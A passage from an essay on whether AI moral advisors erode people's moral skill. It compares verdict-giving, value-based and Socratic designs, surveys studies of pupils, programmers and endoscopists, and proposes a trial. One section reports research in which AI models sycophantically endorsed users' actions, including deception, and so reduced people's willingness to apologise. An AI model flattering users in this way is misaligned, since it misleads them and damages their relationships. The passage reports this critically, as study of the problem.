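Hovd's main case is the American use of drones to kill suspected terrorists. Drones made air strikes possible with less money, fewer personnel and less political risk, so the United States could carry out many more of them. A legal adviser in the Obama administration defended drone strikes on the grounds that nothing about the technology was unlawful in itself and that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this defence leaves out the scale of the strikes and what life is like for civilians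 who constantly have armed drones overhead, which nobody could learn by considering the technology in the abstract.

The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose its software explains each verdict, and the doctors find each explanation acceptable. One patient, for example, got the bed because she stood to gain more years of life. After 3,000 verdicts, hardly anyone over 75 has received a contested bed. Each doctor judged well, but they saw the explanations one at a time, and nobody was responsible for looking at the pattern. The ethics committee could review the explanations together and count how often life-years outweighed a better chance of survival, provided the stated reasons reflect how the software reached its verdicts.

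Hovd also sees little problem, from an institution's point of view, in moral knowledge moving from professionals to rules and technology. Vallor would disagree, because she thinks moral skills are valuable in themselves. She compares them to handicrafts, whose loss people regret even when machines can make the goods. Hovd's view seems more relevant to A's family, who need the hospital to allocate beds well, however it stores the knowledge. But if Tom can't see what he owes his friend Dana, no institution will make up for it.

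Hovd's claim that institutions are the most likely source of deskilling is plausible for professions, but he supports it with an argument and one extended example, not measurements. Both kinds of deskilling could also happen together. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes and colleagues cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement. Someone who always defers is free-riding on people who don't. If a whole ethics committee deferred to its software, nobody would be left to catch the software's mistakes.

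### One dilemma, three advisors

Designers have proposed several kinds of artificial moral advisor, which are AI systems meant to help people make moral decisions or get better at making them. For example, these advisors would exercise Tom's judgement in different ways in his choice about Dana's novel.

The first comes from Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, who in 2018 proposed an advisor that applies the user's own values. As Landes and colleagues describe it, the user chooses a framework of values, within limits set by moral experts, and the advisor bases its recommendations on that framework. It also checks for biases and other influences that might distort the user's judgement. Suppose Tom put honesty above sparing people's feelings when he set up his advisor. It might warn him that he is tired and eager to avoid a scene, look up how few first-time novelists can live on their earnings,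 and recommend telling Dana the truth.

Tom has practised very little. He ranked some values in the abstract months ago, and the advisor worked out what they imply. If he had put loyalty to friends first, the advisor might have recommended the lie, and he would not have had to ask whether loyalty to Dana requires the truth. Landes and colleagues think that such advisors help only people who already have the right values, and that users may feel their moral work is done once they have entered their settings. They add that people tend to think their own values are better than other people's, which makes users unlikely to revise their settings.

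This seems a little harsh. When the advice conflicts with the user's values, he can reconsider as well as defer or refuse, the only two options allowed by the objection that Landes and colleagues quote. If the advisor recommended the lie and Tom was appalled, he might realise that he had misunderstood loyalty, which would be a moral discovery. The design allows for such discoveries but does little to produce them.

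In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that questions users about their reasoning instead of telling them what to do. It can also supply facts, point out vague concepts, contradictions and biases, and suggest how to carry out a decision. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), Lara defends the idea by arguing that people are autonomous only if they endorse their values after reflection and have the self-control to act on them. He therefore objects to machines that give moral orders, and to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to steer people towards a particular choice.

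Tom tells this assistant that he wants to support Dana. It asks what he means by support and whether he would want the same from her. He remembers how angry he was when a manager praised his work a week before dismissing him. Then he remembers that Dana is about to give up her job. He has clarified a concept, compared two cases and found the decisive reason himself.

How much Tom practises depends on the question the assistant asks. "What will Dana do with your answer?" almost gives the reason away. "Why do you want to say that?" leaves Tom with more of the work, but he may fail to find the reason. A human teacher faces the same choice and adjusts the question to the pupil. Lara also wants his assistant to be neutral about values, which limits what it can correct. In Dishaw's example, a hedge fund manager sees no reason to avoid what he admits is wrong. If his views are consistent, a neutral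 assistant will find no contradiction to point out.

Landes and colleagues favour the Socratic design, but the advisor they have in mind could also prompt Tom to think by making a statement. It might tell him that praising the novel is right because praise will give Dana the most pleasure this evening. Tom may lie to her if he takes this as advice, but if he examines it, he may notice that it considers only this evening and not the rest of her life. He then practises finding the flaw in an argument, which helps prepare him to deal with bad advice.

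| What the situation demands | Verdict with reasons | Advisor with Tom's values | Socratic assistant | Advisor meant to inspire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Tom | Tom or the advisor | Tom | Tom |
| Finding what matters | The system | The advisor | Tom, with prompting | Tom and the advisor |
| Weighing it | The system, unless Tom checks | The advisor, using Tom's values | Tom | Tom |
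| Explaining the decision | The system | The advisor | Tom | Tom |
| Talking to Dana | Tom | Tom | Tom | Tom |

The last row matters a good deal on Vallor's account, because honesty includes knowing how and when to tell the truth. Tom could have an excellent conversation with a Socratic assistant and then hurt Dana needlessly by telling her about the novel at her birthday dinner. The first row is also a limitation, because in most of these designs Tom practises noticing moral problems only by having to realise he has one before he asks. An advisor that watched for moral problems on his behalf would remove even that practice.

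Designs that require the most effort from users may be the hardest to sell. Landes and colleagues admit that their design goes against the expectation that digital assistants should make life easier.

### Pupils, programmers and endoscopists

Studies of other skills give some idea of how these differences might affect learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks. A second group could also use a GPT-4 chatbot that readily gave answers, and a third had a version that gave hints but not the solution. All the pupils then took an exam without help. The table compares the two chatbot groups with the pupils who had no chatbot.

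| | Score during practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that gave answers | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The pupils who got answers did not realise that they had learned less. If moral learning works similarly, someone who relies on an advisor's verdicts may make better decisions while she has the advisor, and not notice that her own judgement is getting worse.

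The result is only moderately encouraging for the Socratic assistant. Hints prevented the harm, but pupils who had them did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised with their books. The chatbot that gave hints also had the correct solutions and teachers' guidance on common mistakes. A moral advisor has no answer key for hard cases, so it may have no basis for choosing which way to guide the user.

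*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is more relevant to the question of explanations. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, and let about half of them use an AI assistant that could write the code. Programmers who had the assistant did not finish significantly faster than the others, and they averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

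Results within the assistant group varied with how people used the assistant. Those who mostly handed over the writing or debugging averaged less than 40%, while those who asked conceptual questions, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more. This suggests that explanations can protect learning, but the subgroups were tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked more questions. These programmers had also asked for the explanations they read, whereas a system that attaches reasons to every verdict will give them to many people who never wondered why.

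Both experiments concern people acquiring a skill, while *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines whether experienced doctors lose one. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during an examination. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

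This study is the closest of the three to moral judgement in two respects. The skill consists largely in noticing things, as moral skill does on Schuster and Lazar's account. A doctor who misses a growth also usually gets no immediate sign, much as someone who overlooks a moral consideration may never find out. But the study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. The AI also only marked places on a screen and gave no reasons.

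People can learn from machines as well. Landes and colleagues mention research that found professional Go players improved after they saw how AI programs approach the game. These players still chose their own moves in competitive games and found out whether they had won. Most people get less practice at hard moral decisions, and much less clear feedback.

### Advice that flatters

An advisor can also give people practice in judging badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

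The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, about 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either took their side or did not. When the system took their side, people were about 25% more convinced afterwards that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

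This evidence is directly about a moral matter, unlike the studies of pupils and doctors. But it covers only what people said they were willing to do after one conversation. It doesn't show whether they apologised, or whether they would judge the next quarrel any worse without the AI.

There are good reasons to worry about the long-term effect on moral skill. A flattering advisor provides neither the honest model that Vallor's learner needs nor the accurate feedback on her performance that Schuster and Lazar's learner needs. Someone who discusses every quarrel with it gets plenty of practice at building a case for herself, and its reasons strengthen that case. A Socratic assistant can also flatter, with questions such as "Did he ever apologise to you?" A better assistant would ask how the other person would describe the quarrel.

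### A trial of moral skill

None of these studies measured people's unaided moral judgement after months of using an advisor. A randomised trial could do so by assigning adults to four groups for six months. One group would have an advisor that gave only verdicts, another would have one that gave verdicts with reasons, a third would have one that only asked questions, and the fourth would have no advisor. All three advisors would run on the same model, and participants would bring them their own dilemmas at least once a week. Without the fourth group, researchers could find that one design was better than another, but not whether it built skill or eroded it more slowly.

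Everyone would take a test at the start and another three months after losing access to the advisor. The second test would use new cases and allow no help. It should include the following:

1. A long exchange of messages in which one detail matters morally and nothing draws attention to it, to test noticing.
2. Pairs of cases that look alike but differ in the feature that supplies the reason, and pairs that look different but share it.
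3. An explanation of each verdict, scored by people who don't know which group the participant was in.
4. Reports from a friend or colleague, also unaware of the group, on how the participant has handled recent conflicts.

In hard cases, the scorers would have to accept opposite verdicts if participants supported those verdicts well. Otherwise, participants who had merely picked up the advisor's opinions might score highly because the scorers shared those opinions.

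The trial would have to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 251 people in each group. That difference is roughly a third of the one Shen and Tamkin found between programmers with and without the assistant. With four groups, about 1,000 people would have to finish the trial, so about 1,500 would have to start if a third dropped out.

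If the group with verdicts alone did worse than the group with no advisor, that would be good evidence of deskilling. If the group with reasons did just as badly, the reasons would not have prevented it. If the group with reasons did better than the group with no advisor, reading reasons would count as practice, and much of the worry about deskilling would not apply to systems that give them.

Two practical problems could hide a real effect. People without an advisor might ask an ordinary chatbot, so researchers would have to record what else participants used. People who got only questions might find them tiresome and give up, and researchers should still include them when comparing the groups, because an advisor that works only for the few who put up with it won't do much to improve most people's moral skill.

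Adults may also have too much experience to lose much skill in six months. Vallor's argument applies at least as much to people who never acquire the skill, so it would be worth running the trial separately with teenagers and following them for longer. Testing Hovd's claim would require a different trial that assigned whole hospitals to different systems and checked whether their ethics committees noticed when a series of acceptable verdicts added up to an unfair policy.
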